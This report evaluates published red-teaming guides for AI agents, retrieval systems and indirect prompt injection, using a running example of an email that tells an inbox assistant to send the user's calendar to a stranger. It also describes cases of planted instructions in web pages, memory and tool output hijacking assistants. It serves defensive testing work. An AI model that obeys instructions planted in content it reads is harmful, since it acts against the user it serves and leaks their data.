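# Gaps in red-teaming guidance for AI agents, retrieval-augmented generation and indirect prompt injection

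## What do agents, retrieval and indirect prompt injection change about red teaming?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Computer security adopted the term from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. To red-team an AI system, people or other AI models search for inputs that make it break its rules, and the developer fixes what it can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the goal as discovering and patching exploits before anyone uses them in real attacks.

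For some years, red teamers usually tested chatbots by typing something hostile and judging the reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes earlier tests as largely limited in scope, often to simple chatbot exchanges. Developers have since connected models to mailboxes, browsers and company files, so hostile input no longer has to come from the user.

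Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, includes a sentence among its ordinary text that tells any AI assistant reading it to send the stranger a copy of the user's calendar. The user did not write that sentence and may never see it. A human secretary would mention the odd request and carry on with the summary. The assistant may do the same, or it may follow the instruction and send the calendar.

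Specialists call the stranger's sentence an *indirect prompt injection*, which means hostile instructions placed in content that the system reads, such as a web page, email or document. In a *direct* prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. If the assistant sends the calendar, the stranger has achieved *agent hijacking*, a term used in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST.

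### Four kinds of document

Someone who wants to test the inbox assistant will find plenty to read, but much of it was not meant as testing instructions.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gives the inbox case a name, a catalogue number and a statement of what the attacker must control. Its stated purpose is to provide a common language that would inform "future practice guides", and it is not itself a practice guide. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index of them. The draft has the same stated purpose.

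OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a well-known list of risks for language-model applications, which helps teams avoid overlooking any. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites two entries from the list, "Unbounded Consumption" and "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". Such entries identify a risk, but the team must still work out how to test for it.

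A testing procedure is a set of steps that a second team could repeat: who plants the email, in which mailbox, how many times, and what to record. A recommendation to test can be mistaken for a procedure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organisations to red-team their control measures with humans and AI systems before deploying them. This is sound advice, but it doesn't explain how to run a test with a planted email.

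A benchmark is a collection of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Gray Swan and the UK institute built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from a public competition. It contains 4,700 selected attacks covering 44 scenarios, and they ran it against 19 models. Running a benchmark unchanged is a *static test*. In an *adaptive test*, the attackers develop their attacks against the particular system being tested. CAISI's hijacking experiments showed that the choice between static and adaptive tests can change the result greatly. Benchmarks also reflect what their builders worried about. Among those that Vassilev and colleagues list, six measure whether jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions) succeed, and one, AgentDojo, measures whether data returned by a tool can hijack an agent.

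### How agents and retrieval systems work

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as sending email or running code. NIST, NSA and CISA describe the usual design as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. (Their document has "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier NIST publications had AI, and expands the name of NIST's centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI.) The model itself only produces text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into actions, in a loop:

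1. The software assembles an input from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request for a summary.
2. The model generates a request to the mail tool for the morning's messages.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the messages to the input, the stranger's among them.
4. The model processes the longer input and generates either the summary or another tool request. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task, exhausts its budget or refuses.

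The stranger's sentence enters at the third step. If the attack works, its effect appears at the fourth, as requests to open the calendar and then send it. Many agents also have a memory, which holds the conversation, intermediate results and, in some products, notes that are kept for later sessions.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model draw on collections too large to fit in its input, such as ten years of email. Software splits the documents into passages and stores each with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. Because no person picks the passages, the stranger's email could sit in the store for months until a question about an unrelated meeting retrieves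 it. Dehghantanha distinguishes attacks that alter the stored collection from attacks that influence what a given question retrieves, and the two need different tests. An agent that uses a retrieval system as one of its tools has the weaknesses of both.

### Why an email can work as a command

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that the attacker would be the user. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions. They built a mock assistant with search, email, an address book and a memory, and also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Planted instructions steered both. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar material worked when it arrived through a web page. Passing a test of typed prompts was therefore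 poor evidence that the system would resist attacks through web pages. The paper demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they succeed. In code-completion tools, the effect was considerably weaker when the planted text sat inside a larger program.

This happens because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with everything else relevant to the task in what CAISI calls "a unified input", so the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text. In the ITPro article *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'" (a token is the small unit of text that a model processes).

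Databases once had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for a name or an address, and the database executes them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's text, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate commands from data, but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

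Many developers label the email as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. *SecPO* (2026) trains the model to take instructions only from the part of the input reserved for trusted text. *SecPO* assumes that the agent already knows which text to trust, which is easy with a stranger's email but harder when a colleague's message quotes a stranger's text.

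A further difficulty, which better labelling does not remove, is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. "Do what Priya asks in her last email" is a reasonable request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security companies, makes this point and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model as untrusted and having other software decide which actions may go ahead.

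*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved a related result, that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not rule out protection by software outside the model, and it does not estimate how often an attack will succeed. Testers can therefore assume that some injection will get through to a model without that separation, and should instead find out how often this happens, what resources the attacker needs, and whether the rest of the system stops the damage.

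### What a chatbot test would miss

A tester who treats the inbox assistant as a chatbot and reads only its reply will pass it if the summary is accurate, polite and free of confidential material, even though the assistant may also have sent the calendar. A hijacked agent can still complete the user's task, and the evidence that it also carried out the attacker's task is in the record of tool calls. In an OpenAI demonstration reported by TechInformed, an automated attacker planted an email in an inbox with instructions to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed the instructions. After an update, the defences flagged the attempt.

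The Gray Swan competition suggests that this blind spot is large. Direct attacks produced prohibited content in 4.8% of sessions and prohibited actions in 4.2%, so a tester who tried only direct attacks would see little difference between the two. Indirect attacks produced prohibited content in 15.9% of sessions and prohibited actions in 36.8%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though contestants chose their own methods and the results are pooled rather than drawn from matched trials.

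A chatbot test also doesn't account for who wrote the hostile text. The tester plays a dishonest user, but in the inbox case the user is honest and usually the victim, and the attacker has no access to the assistant. Who wrote the text also affects how a failure is diagnosed. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. Sending a calendar because of a planted email and sending one for no external reason are different failures with different remedies. To tell them apart, the tester needs a record of what entered the model's input and where it came from.

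Starting every test case in a fresh session is good practice with a chatbot because it keeps one case from contaminating the next, but it can hide failures in an agent with memory. Greshake and colleagues had their mock assistant store part of an injection in its memory and then reset the session. The assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation, at which point it read its notes and the injection took effect again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a later case in a real product, ChatGPT's macOS app. An untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory, and the app then sent the user's subsequent conversations to a server under the attacker's control.

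### What a tester needs from a guide

Anyone testing the inbox assistant has to make five decisions, and a useful guide would help with each. This report assesses the published guides against the list below, which does not come from a standards body.

1. Which parts of the system to test. The model is one part. The others are the tools, any store of retrieved documents, the memory, and the checks that stand between a requested action and its execution. For the inbox assistant that means, at a minimum, reading mail, sending mail, opening the calendar and writing notes.

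2. What access the attacker is assumed to have. Vassilev and colleagues separate *query access*, the ability to put questions to the system, from *resource control*, the ability to change something it will read. The stranger has only the latter, and only over one email. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account is a harder case, since the assistant has better reasons to trust the message. The guide should also settle whether the attacker knows which model is in use and may try again after a failure.

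3. A procedure. It should cover how to set up a mailbox with no real data in it, where to place the test message, which ordinary task to give the assistant, what to log, and when to inspect the memory and start a second session.

4. A scoring rule. The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and it means little until someone defines an attempt. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded some 62,000 times, or 3.4%. Counted by session, the average rate was 12.7%. On the benchmark built from the best attacks, most agents failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. The rule must also cover near misses. If the model requests the calendar and a permission check blocks the request, the attack has beaten the model and failed against the system, and a single score conceals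 one of those facts.

5. A stopping rule. Models vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on the tenth try. If a hundred independent tries of the same attack all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and the result tells the tester nothing about attacks nobody attempted. A guide should therefore set the number of tries, or the hours of expert effort, after which a team may stop and report. It should also name the changes that reopen the test, such as a new model or a new tool: a mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

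## What do the general red-teaming guides say about these systems?

Two long public guides give general instructions for red-teaming generative AI. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is 76 pages long and relies heavily on checklists. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes a 15-step process, from deciding to form a red team to checking the repairs. The institute published the first version in September 2024, and the latest version listed on its website is 1.10, from March 2025.

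Both guides discuss hostile content in retrieved documents, and OWASP's covers agents at some length. But they give little specific instruction on how to test the inbox assistant with the planted email. OWASP's guide mostly names tests, and the Japanese institute's mostly gives steps for organising any red-team exercise.

### Indirect prompt injection

Section 3.1 of the Japanese guide defines indirect prompt injection and describes two routes for the attack. In the first, the attacker sets up a web page containing malicious prompts, then gives the model its address and asks for a summary or translation. In the second, the attacker hides the prompts in material that a RAG system will retrieve, and an ordinary user receives the poisoned answer. The stranger's email is an example of the second route. A red team can test the first route from the chat window, but to test the second it has to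 plant material where the system will find it.

According to a table in the same section, the attacker manipulates the query in direct injection and "resources" in indirect injection. Resources here are documents and web pages that the system takes in while running. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar distinction between query access and resource control.

The institute's example of indirect injection shows a system giving a bad answer, not taking a bad action. Its general description of prompt injection also covers theft of confidential information and unauthorised operations. A tester who relied on this example alone could make the chatbot tester's mistake of reading only the summary.

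OWASP's guide discusses the same attack in several places. Its quick-start pages describe prompt injection as tricking the model into breaking its rules or leaking sensitive information, but don't specify who tricks the model or where the text comes from. Section 4, on threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), gives an example in which a malicious actor submits a product review containing a phishing link. The model retrieves the review and repeats the link in its summary, and the user clicks it.

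In this example, the hostile content arrives through retrieval, but the attack works if the model just copies a link, without obeying any instruction. A team that built its tests from it would scan answers for bad links and might never check the record of tool calls. The other example in which the user is the victim concerns deepfake audio and video, which is even less like an attack through the inbox.

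Two shorter passages come closer. In section 3, OWASP describes agent hijacking without using the term, warning that attackers may influence a model used as a "reasoning engine" so that it selects particular actions "regardless of user intent". In section 7, it tells testers to cover every path by which input reaches the model, such as typed chat and data retrieved from a store. A tester of the inbox assistant needs that advice, but it is only one line in a long list.

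### Retrieval

Section 6 of the OWASP guide has a checklist headed "Knowledge Retrieval Security Testing", with eight entries of a few words each. They include poisoning the database of embeddings, manipulating search results, poisoning caches and staging attacks that span several documents.

A team would still have to make several choices before it could carry out the first of these. It could write a hostile document straight into the database, or submit one through the normal upload form as an outsider would. The direct method is quicker, but it skips any checks on uploads and so may exaggerate the danger. The team would also have to choose how many ordinary documents to include alongside the hostile one, and which questions to ask afterwards. Two competent teams could therefore follow the same checklist entry and get very different results.

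OWASP says more about a different retrieval problem: people obtaining documents they shouldn't see. In Section 3, it explains that a RAG assistant in an organisation with complicated permissions lets an attacker ask in plain language for data that would otherwise be hard to find. It cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, which mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. In Section 7, it therefore recommends testing how a RAG system handles permissions on confidential documents. Because the attacker in these cases is the person typing, a system can pass that test and still fail when an honest user's query retrieves a hostile document.

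OWASP also recommends checking that answers reflect the retrieved material, a property called groundedness. This is a sensible way to catch invented facts, but it can't detect a planted document. If someone adds a false refund policy to the document store and the assistant repeats it accurately, the answer is still grounded. A team that reports groundedness without a separate poisoning test could mistake a good score for evidence of security.

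The Japan AI Safety Institute went further on retrieval than on anything else in its revision. Its staff red-teamed a working RAG system, and the institute says version 1.10 explains that exercise step by step and collects the results in a document. The main guide covers only principles, an annex covers the practical points, and a supplement in Japanese shows the paperwork that such an exercise produces. A worked example is much more useful to a new team than a list of test names, because the team can compare its own plan and findings with a finished set.

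The main guide also asks the team to find out which sources the system consults (section 6.3.2). It covers systems that consult nothing external, an internal database, or the internet. Data in an internal database may contain malicious code, while on the internet an attacker can plant material or redirect the system to a fraudulent site. An inbox doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it is private like an internal database but any stranger with the address can add to it. A team that classed it as internal could easily underestimate how exposed it is.

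### Agents

The OWASP guide has far more text on agents than its reputation as a chatbot-era guide might suggest. Section 3 defines agents and lists new ways to attack them, including through tool connections and over several steps. Section 6 has seven checklist entries on agents, tools and plug-ins, which cover limits on what each tool can access, the security of function calls (the model's requests to run a tool) and verification of what tools return.

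A later checklist in section 6, on systems in operation, suits the inbox case even better. OWASP advises testers to verify that an agent stays within its defined capabilities and doesn't make decisions that need human oversight. It also advises them to trace each of the AI's actions back to the input that prompted it, which would give them the record needed to diagnose a hijacking.

Appendix D sets out 12 groups of tasks for agents, each with suggested steps and an expected product. The group on memory has testers reset the agent's context, simulate data leaks between sessions and try to overflow the memory. None of these tests quite covers a planted instruction that takes effect in a later session, though a careful team might add that case. The appendix is explicitly a summary, and for detail it refers readers to a separate guide to agents, which was unfinished at the time.

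The Japanese institute names AI agents in section 2.4, as one of three ways for testers to carry out an attack, alongside automated tools and manual work. But its guide covers any system with a language model as a component, including the inbox assistant, and section 6.3.2 discusses several features that make agents dangerous without using the word. For instance, the institute warns that a system that runs commands or program code written by the model could perform "various operations". It also warns that plug-ins with excessive privileges leave a system highly vulnerable, and tells the team to collect information on what each one is allowed to do. For the inbox assistant, the team would need to notice that the mail plug-in can send messages as well as read them, even though a morning summary only requires reading.

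### The guides against the five decisions

The table below sorts what the two guides offer on each subject, then applies the five decisions from the previous section. Numbers in brackets refer to sections of the relevant guide.

| | OWASP | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Mention: hostile review (4), all input paths (7) | Definition with two routes (3.1) |
| RAG | Lists of tests (6, 7) | Description (3.1); worked exercise in companion documents |
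| Agents | Definition (3); lists of tests (6, 7, Appendix D) | Mention as a means of attack (2.4); plug-in privileges and executable output (6.3.2) |
| 1. Parts to test | Model, implementation, whole system, live operation (6) | Whole system, starting from its diagrams (2.5, 6.3.1) |
| 2. Attacker's access | Partial knowledge or an assumed breach for deeply integrated systems (5) | Three levels of tester knowledge (2.4); queries versus resources (3.1) |
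| 3. Procedure | General sequence of activities (6); techniques without full methods (6, 7) | General 15-step process (5.3) |
| 4. Scoring | Attack success rate, detection rate (Appendix A); repeated trials (7) | Team sets criteria for success (2.5) |
| 5. Stopping and retesting | Example of 15 attempts (7); retest after fixes (6) | Team sets number of tries (2.5); list of events that call for new tests (5.2) |

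Both guides do well on the first decision. OWASP divides a test into four phases, only one of which covers the model on its own. The Japanese institute has the team obtain system and network diagrams and trace how information flows into and out of the model, to learn whether someone who controls the model's output could attack the rest of the system. It adds that using a well-tested model over the internet doesn't make the whole system secure.

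OWASP's practical help is uneven across its four phases. It notes that common automated tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, typically specialise in standalone models or web interfaces, so software speeds up the first phase most. OWASP proposes reusing attack patterns found at the model stage as test cases for the later phases. This saves effort, but it could mislead a team testing for planted instructions. A team that reused only the patterns that worked when typed as prompts would have missed the weakness Greshake and colleagues found in Bing Chat.

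OWASP suggests that testers may learn more about systems integrated into a company's business if they have partial knowledge of the internals or start from an assumed breach. In an assumed-breach test, the team gives the attacker some access at the start and studies what happens next. A test of the inbox assistant might begin with the attacker already controlling a colleague's account.

The Japanese institute grades tests by whether the tester knows nothing, something or enough about the system's internals. This is useful, but it doesn't measure what an attacker can alter. A stranger who knows every detail of the assistant's design may only be able to send it an email, while a colleague with no such knowledge may be able to edit its documents. A test plan for an agent should state both what the tester knows about the system and what the attacker can alter.

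OWASP's scoring advice includes useful measures, but a team must combine them for itself. Appendix A defines the attack success rate as the percentage of hostile inputs that succeed, and the detection rate as the percentage that the defences correctly flag. Reporting both would help with near misses. However, the definition of success is loose enough that a planted email that works once in 15 tries scores 100% if the team counts emails and about 7% if it counts tries. OWASP promises future guidance on thresholds and interpretation.

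Section 7 does recommend repeated trials, and it gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. Fifteen is a reasonable illustration but would make a poor rule. If a planted email works on one try in twenty, 15 independent tries would all fail about 46% of the time. If it works on one try in a hundred, they would all fail about 86% of the time, but that success rate would still be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

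The Japanese institute gives no such figure in its discussion of repeat runs (section 2.5). It tells teams to define what counts as a successful attack, choose a number of tries that fits that definition, and log the conditions and results. It also cautions that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails. Section 5.2 lists events that call for another test, including changes to the system prompt, new training and altered security measures. In Appendix C, OWASP recommends assessing generative AI frequently, ideally weekly or more often. A team testing an agent whose tools and documents change all the time would do well to use both a schedule and a list of events that trigger a new test.

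### What NIST's documents add

OWASP refers readers to three NIST documents as the "ultimate references" on the scope of a red-team exercise. One is NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, AI 600-1. According to OWASP's summary, the profile recommends considering the stage of the system's life cycle, the source of each risk, and whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. OWASP also quotes its advice that red teams should have varied backgrounds and expertise in the field where the system will operate. This guidance helps teams set the scope and hire people, but they need other material to design the test itself.

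The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is not meant as a testing manual, so it would be unfair to judge it as one. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the organisation and the application. A team therefore can't use it to look up a tolerable success rate for attacks on an inbox assistant.

Testers can learn what to look for from the taxonomy's section on indirect prompt injection (3.4), which has separate parts on attacks against availability, integrity and privacy. For the inbox assistant, these suggest testing whether the planted email can stop it from producing a summary, make the summary false, or expose the calendar. Chatbot testers often concentrate on a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets the model to produce prohibited material. The taxonomy's index lists direct but not indirect prompt injection under misuse, which is consistent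 with the user being the victim in the inbox case.

The taxonomy gives agents much less space. The executive summary includes models with tools and access to private data in the taxonomy's scope, but the section on the security of agents (3.5) fits on a single page. The draft successor covers agents at far greater length.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, find the taxonomy thorough but repetitive. All three work at the Japanese institute and its parent agency. They point out that "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives, and that model poisoning has three catalogue numbers. They worry that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use, and propose 11 attack types sorted by technical method.

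Their complaint is fair for a reader who wants to learn the field quickly, but the simpler scheme has a drawback for someone designing tests. It groups six of NIST's entries, including direct and indirect injection, under "prompt injection". A team could tick off that heading after testing only typed prompts, without checking whether the system is vulnerable to instructions in incoming email. The repetition in NIST's version at least helps testers remember that one planted email can do several kinds of harm.

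### Can a general process make up the difference?

Kiribuchi and colleagues also write that their own institute's guide mainly aims to outline the overall red-teaming process, so its coverage of adversarial threats "remains limited". The guide has neither detailed explanations of attacks nor a full taxonomy of them, and they offer their paper as a complement. Because this assessment comes from inside the institute, it is good evidence of the guide's purpose and a reason not to treat the guide as a catalogue of attacks.

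In the guide's defense, a general process can be applied to any system, including ones that didn't exist when the institute wrote it, and it will go out of date more slowly than a list of attacks. For the inbox assistant, the diagrams would show that mail enters the model's input and that the model's output triggers tools. The questions about sources would reveal that strangers can write to the mailbox, and the check on plug-ins would show that the assistant can send messages. A team that put those facts together should think of a planted email by itself. It would then choose a criterion for success, such as the calendar being sent outside the organization, and a number of attempts.

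I find this reply convincing for experienced teams and much less so for others.

The institute expects whoever plans the attacks to be highly expert, with knowledge of attack methods and real cases, and recommends hiring outsiders if the organisation has nobody suitable. Such experts would probably have thought of the planted email anyway. A company testing its first assistant needs more help with the details and is also the most likely to assume a general guide is complete. Even experts' results will be hard to compare if the process lets each team choose its own attacks and success criteria.

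OWASP has a stronger defence, because its guide addresses agents and system-level testing directly. OWASP also calls the guide an introductory primer, and states in sections 6 and 7 that it offers a concise list of techniques rather than fully developed methodologies. It suggests that the list may be enough for many organisations, which can pick the items that suit them. That seems right for a team that already knows how to turn "tool output verification" into an experiment. *AI security testing*, from a separate project called OWASP AI Exchange, lists agent threats that go beyond single-turn tests, such as lasting corruption of an agent's memory, and refers readers to a separate agent guide.

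The 2025 primer also promised later papers with practical procedures, and OWASP has since produced one. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase methodology. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual covers the poisoning of RAG collections and tests whether an attack can outlast a single session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. NeuralTrust also reports that its scoring measures include pass@k, which would give the chance that at least one of a set number of tries succeeds and so clear up the confusion between counting emails and counting tries. NeuralTrust has an interest in praising the manual, whose appendix features one of the company's own attack techniques. The manual was still a draft open for public comment in July 2026.

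## How much of the gap have guides written for agents closed?

OWASP's primer summarised 12 groups of agent tests in an appendix and left the details to a guide that was still unfinished. That guide, the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, came out on May 28, 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, produced it with the OWASP AI Exchange.

The guide closes much of the gap on what to test in an agent. It helps less with how to plant hostile content, and teams still have to work out for themselves how to score results and when to stop. Most other documents written for agents since 2025 are lists of risks, which also help mainly with what to test.

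### How the alliance's guide turns a risk into a test

Huang et al. (2025) wrote their guide for experienced security testers who can already attack ordinary software and want to know how testing agents differs. The guide sorts the tests into 12 categories.

| Category | What testers try to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Authorisation and control hijacking | Issue unauthorised commands, or get the agent to keep permissions after a task ends |
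| 2. Checker out of the loop | Suppress or delay the alerts that should bring in a human or automated checker |
| 3. Critical system interaction | Send unsafe commands to equipment through the agent |
| 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | Change the agent's task, all at once or in small steps |
| 5. Hallucination exploitation | Provoke invented facts and see whether later steps build on them |
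| 6. Impact chain and blast radius | Compromise one agent and see how far the damage spreads |
| 7. Knowledge base poisoning | Alter training data, outside sources or stored knowledge |
| 8. Memory and context manipulation | Plant misleading notes, or reach one session's data from another |
| 9. Multi-agent exploitation | Forge or alter messages between agents |
| 10. Resource and service exhaustion | Use up computing power, memory, quotas or money |
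| 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | Swap in tampered plug-ins, libraries or services |
| 12. Untraceability | Suppress logs and see whether investigators can still trace an action |

A team testing the inbox assistant could skip the categories on industrial equipment and groups of agents, but at least half of the list applies directly.

Each category in the guide starts with what the team should find out, followed by sub-tests. There are 86 sub-tests in total, and most list properties to check and then numbered "actionable steps". In the memory category, the team should find weaknesses in how the agent keeps its state and separates its sessions. One of the seven memory sub-tests (4.8.3) checks whether malicious context in the memory influences later decisions. The tester inserts misleading context, gives the agent follow-up tasks and watches for effects over several interactions.

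That sub-test covers a case missing from OWASP's appendix, which had testers reset and overflow the memory, but not plant an instruction and check for it later. A team that ran the sub-test would have had a good chance of catching the weakness Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in their mock assistant, where an injection stayed in memory after a reset.

The steps don't specify how the misleading context gets into the memory. A tester could write it straight into the memory store, or send it in an email and let the assistant save it. Writing it directly shows how much harm it can do once stored. Sending the email also shows whether a stranger can get it stored, which matters more to the user. The two failures differ in severity, and readers of the results can tell them apart only if the team records which method it used.

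The guide also covers two things that a chatbot test would not need. In a sub-test on untraceability (4.12.3), testers set off a chain of actions and check whether the logs connect the agent's first step to each tool it activated. Huang calls this key to testing an agent from end to end, but also the most complex part, because tools and actions vary too much for a generic method. To test authorisation, testers request a sensitive operation and verify that the operation still requires approval. For the inbox assistant, they could have it try to send the calendar to an outside address and check whether the software stops to ask the user.

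Some of the 86 sub-tests are closer to goals than to instructions. Huang warns that some methods are "emerging practices rather than established standards", and that the more advanced ones may require tools still under development.

### Planted content

Huang covers retrieved content mainly under knowledge base poisoning. In the sub-test on external sources (4.7.2), the tester alters data in a source the agent uses, then monitors what the agent does after retrieving it. The tester also checks whether the agent compares outside information with trusted internal knowledge and how it handles conflicting sources. In the next sub-test, on the agent's own store, the tester inserts false or malicious entries, checks whether integrity monitoring flags them, and tries to restore an earlier version. The restoration step is easy to forget, but a company will need it if it discovers a poisoned document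 in a live system.

These tests mostly treat retrieved content as information that might be false. The stranger's email need not contain any false statements. It is a genuine email that arrived by the normal route, and nobody altered it afterwards. The sub-test looks for an agent that validates the accuracy and integrity of everything it reads, but such an agent could find nothing wrong with the email and then obey it. A team could also complete every step by changing a price in a spreadsheet, without planting an instruction.

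Hostile instructions also appear elsewhere in the guide, in places a reader might not connect with email. In a multi-agent sub-test (4.9.9), the tester writes replies from subordinate agents and sends them to the agent in charge. The replies contain embedded instructions, which might aim to trigger a tool, corrupt the memory or override the plan. If the hostile text came from the mail tool instead of a subordinate agent, the test would be nearly the same as the inbox test. In a supply-chain sub-test (4.11.3), the tester intercepts data from an outside service and adds something malicious to it.

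Under authorisation (4.1.1), Huang also asks testers to assess whether an agent can ignore instructions from one connected tool server that are meant to change how it uses another. This is indirect prompt injection through a tool, but none of the three numbered steps that follow covers it.

The planted email therefore falls partly under four of the 12 categories, and no single category fully covers it. If a team divided the categories among its members, each member could reasonably expect someone else to test the email. The guide doesn't use the term "indirect prompt injection", so searching for it won't help.

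Huang's 15 example prompts, spread over five sub-tests, could also mislead a team. All are requests that someone would type to an agent, such as telling it to skip an approval, and none is text to place in a document. They are useful for testing how an agent responds to a dishonest user, but a team that modelled its other tests on them would repeat the chatbot tester's assumption that the attacker and the user are the same person.

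### Measuring the results

Huang puts metrics "beyond the scope" of the guide and encourages testers to agree on their own, but the guide suggests four: the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the percentage of attempts that succeed, the time taken to contain a weakness, and the number of malicious actions that nobody detected. These suit agents well, and the measures of detection and containment would help with near misses because they can show that a system stopped an attack after it had succeeded against the model. But the guide doesn't define an attempt, so the percentage of successful attempts has the same flaw as OWASP's attack success rate. The guide lists standardised metrics among its priorities for future work.

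The guide also has no rule on repeating tests. Huang notes that an agent can act differently on identical inputs, yet most of the steps have the tester do something and observe the result, as though one run were enough. Suppose an agent has ten separate weaknesses, each of which appears in one try out of ten. A team that tests for each weakness once will find one on average, and about 35% of the time it will find none.

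Running one scenario 100 times for each of the 86 sub-tests would take 8,600 runs, though, even without varying the wording. Few companies will do that for an email assistant, so they need to know which tests to run most. The guide excludes risk prioritisation and threat modelling from its scope, and refers readers to a separate framework called MAESTRO for threat modelling. These are reasonable limits for one document, but a team that hasn't worked out what its attackers can reach has no basis for deciding whether to devote a day to testing planted emails or forged credentials.

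The list of tools near the end may be more immediately useful to less experienced teams. It includes AgentDojo, which Huang describes as having 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in settings such as email clients and banking portals. AgentDojo measures whether attacks succeed and whether the agent still does its ordinary work. A beginner could probably get an inbox test working sooner with AgentDojo than with the 12 categories, but running the benchmark unchanged is only a static test.

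### Lists of risks for agents

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025) is a guide to threats and mitigations for people who build and defend agents. It introduces threat modelling through four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how to respond and whether the response was good enough. Its chapters cover agent architecture, threats, mitigations, and threat models for four example scenarios. It has no chapter on testing, which is how a team would answer the fourth question.

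The guide is still useful for planning a test. Its reference architecture separates the application, agent, models, tools and services, long-term memory and retrieval sources, so the team can use it as an inventory to check its own system against. OWASP also explains the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks an agent into using privileges that the person doesn't have. In the inbox case, the assistant has access to the calendar that the stranger lacks.

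OWASP adds that an agent can chain several tools in ways that bypass the intended controls, even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. The inbox assistant may be allowed to read the calendar and send email, and both permission checks may work, but the harm comes from doing one after the other. A team that tests each tool separately will miss the attack.

The OWASP guide has little on retrieval. It names knowledge poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks of RAG, then refers readers to "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in OWASP's general list of risks for language-model applications, because it considers these problems not specific to agents. This is logical, but inconvenient for anyone who opened a specialised guide to test an agent that uses RAG.

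One of the most practical resources, OWASP's public collection of deliberately vulnerable agents built with popular software frameworks, gets only a brief mention. OWASP offers the agents as demonstrations, but a team could also use them to check its own procedure. If the planned test misses a known flaw in one of these agents, the team should fix the test before trusting a clean result on the inbox assistant.

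OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the main risks. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, including agents. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Such lists help teams use the same name for the same attack and make it harder to overlook a whole class of attacks. But a tester who has found the right entry for the planted email must still decide what to put in the mailbox, what task to give the assistant, how many times to try and what to count as success.

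### The US government's programme

In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information about agent security, and in February it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The request gathered evidence and the initiative set up a programme of work, so neither gave testers a procedure.

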